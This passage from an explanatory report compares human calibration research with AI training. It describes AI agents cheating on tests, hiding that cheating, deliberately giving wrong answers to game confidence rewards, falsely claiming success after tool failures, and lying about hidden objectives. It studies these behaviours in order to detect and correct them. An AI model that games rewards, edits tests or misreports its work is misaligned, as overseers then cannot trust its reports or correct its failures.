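An agent gains from confessing only when doing so can't lose it the task reward. But the agent still earns a point for cheating, so the separate reward for confessing makes cheating easier to detect but no less attractive. Developers would have to use the confessions to improve the tests. If they punished the agent for what it confessed, it would again have a reason to hide its cheating.

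Separate rewards might also prevent confidence reward hacking. If the Brier penalty affected only how a model learns to state its confidence, a deliberately wrong answer would lose the correctness reward and gain nothing. This is an inference, and it assumes the training algorithm can apply each reward to its own part of the output. Damani and colleagues achieved the same separation by training a second model to judge confidence, but it did worse on unfamiliar questions. They suggest that a single model benefits from using the same internal information for its answers and its confidence.

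#### What later tests found

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested what six models reported after a tool visibly failed, for example when a web page didn't load or a test runner crashed. People labelled 3,600 responses. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses in the ordinary condition, 9.3% with "transparency", and 0.8% with an "evidence contract". Such a large drop suggests that the models could usually recognise the failure and that the problem was mostly in how they reported it.

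*Spilling the Beans* describes a related method that fine-tunes models to report on themselves. Questioning the fine-tuned models detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The original model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. However, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) concludes from a controlled study that models' disclosure of failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, though it doesn't establish how common the problem is in real use.

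#### Failures that no model confesses

A model can confess only the failures it can detect. Suppose an agent has 100 failures: 40 are shortcuts it took knowingly and 60 are misunderstandings of the software. If it confesses 95% of the shortcuts and none of the misunderstandings, it reports 38 of the 100, even though it is honest about nearly all the failures it knows about. Tests that provoke rule-breaking mostly measure whether a model confesses to knowing shortcuts. The agent will probably also fail to confess a mistake that it makes on every attempt for the same reason.

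The grader that scores the confessions has a similar limit. If it can't tell whether the agent edited the tests, it may reward a denial that sounds sincere. Researchers can avoid this by planting failures themselves, but then the agent practises confessing only the kinds of failure they thought of.

### Feedback, memory, copies and reputation

Models also learn and work under different conditions from people. No experiment discussed here isolates the effects of these differences, so most of what follows is inference.

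Models get far more feedback, which should make calibration easier. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers made 2,200 judgments, while Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions with several attempts at each. A longer record also makes it easier to tell overconfidence from bad luck. But the advantage is much smaller when results are slow or expensive to get, as when checking whether a repair survives a year of use. More practice also gives a model more chances to find a loophole or learn a grader's mistakes.

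A person remembers last week's failures, but a deployed model usually starts each task without any record of earlier ones unless its developers provide one. This makes it harder for the model to detect that its confidence has become too high, for instance after a company changes its software. However, the lack of a record also prevents a mistake that Fleming and colleagues' participants made, which was to let their confidence on recent trials influence their next prediction even though the difficulty never changed.

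A model's ability can change quickly during training. The model Damani and colleagues trained became far more accurate on HotpotQA, so a confidence level that was right early on would later have been much too low. This makes calibration harder, though they suggest, without having tested it, that having to keep adjusting may also help a model generalise to new questions.

An unsafe reward is also more dangerous when ability changes during training. Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of solving a type of problem and could reach 80% with practice. With a doubled Brier penalty, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.12 at the start and 0.48 at the end. If the model learns early on to give up, it may never get the practice that would have made trying worthwhile. A person can persist because she expects to improve, but this kind of training mostly reinforces behavior that already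 earns more reward.

Developers can run thousands of copies of a model with the same weights, the internal parameters that training adjusts. This makes calibration easier to measure and correct, because developers can combine every copy's results and apply one correction to all of them. No profession can pool its experience so completely. But copies also tend to share mistakes. Suppose 100 copies each make a repair with a 90% chance of success. If their errors are independent, the chance that 20 or more fail is about one in 500. If one shared misunderstanding causes all the errors, there is a 10% chance that all 100 fail. Confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so ordinary calibration figures don't distinguish them. Human experts share misconceptions too, as Koriat's students did, but probably less completely.

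A model has no career to protect, which could make it easier for it to express doubt than for a doctor, who may fear losing face or her patients' trust. But the risk of exposure also gives human advisers some reason not to bluff, and a model lacks this restraint because no user will remember it as an individual. Its developer does have a reputation, but may protect it by making the product sound confident. The net effect probably depends on whether training rewards confident wording.

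### Is the human record still a useful precedent?

A developer could reasonably argue that the human research has little to offer. Its best examples, such as rain forecasters, can't affect the outcomes they predict. Many of its experiments concern problems that models don't have, such as students misunderstanding a payment table. Deliberate failure was a minor curiosity in Moore and Healy's experiment, but it made some of Tan and colleagues' models useless. Feedback on confidence has rarely been shown to improve people's resolution, but training has clearly improved it in some models. A developer can also test thousands of a model's judgments directly, which is better evidence about that model than an experiment on 80 students.

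The last point is hard to dispute, and it means that nobody should use the human studies to estimate how much a training method will help a model. But the developer still has to design the test and interpret the result, and much of the human research that helps with this isn't specific to people. The difference between calibration and resolution, the artefacts behind the hard-easy effect, and the problem of an employer who never sees how the applicants she rejected would have performed all concern probabilities and outcomes, so they apply to any judge, including a model that can fail on purpose.

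Even the theory of safe rewards has roots in research on testing people. Tan and colleagues say the closest earlier work to theirs is a 1966 *Psychometrika* article by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. That article combined a proper scoring rule with a fixed bonus for including the right answer, and described a truncated logarithmic score like the one that resisted hacking in Tan and colleagues' experiments.
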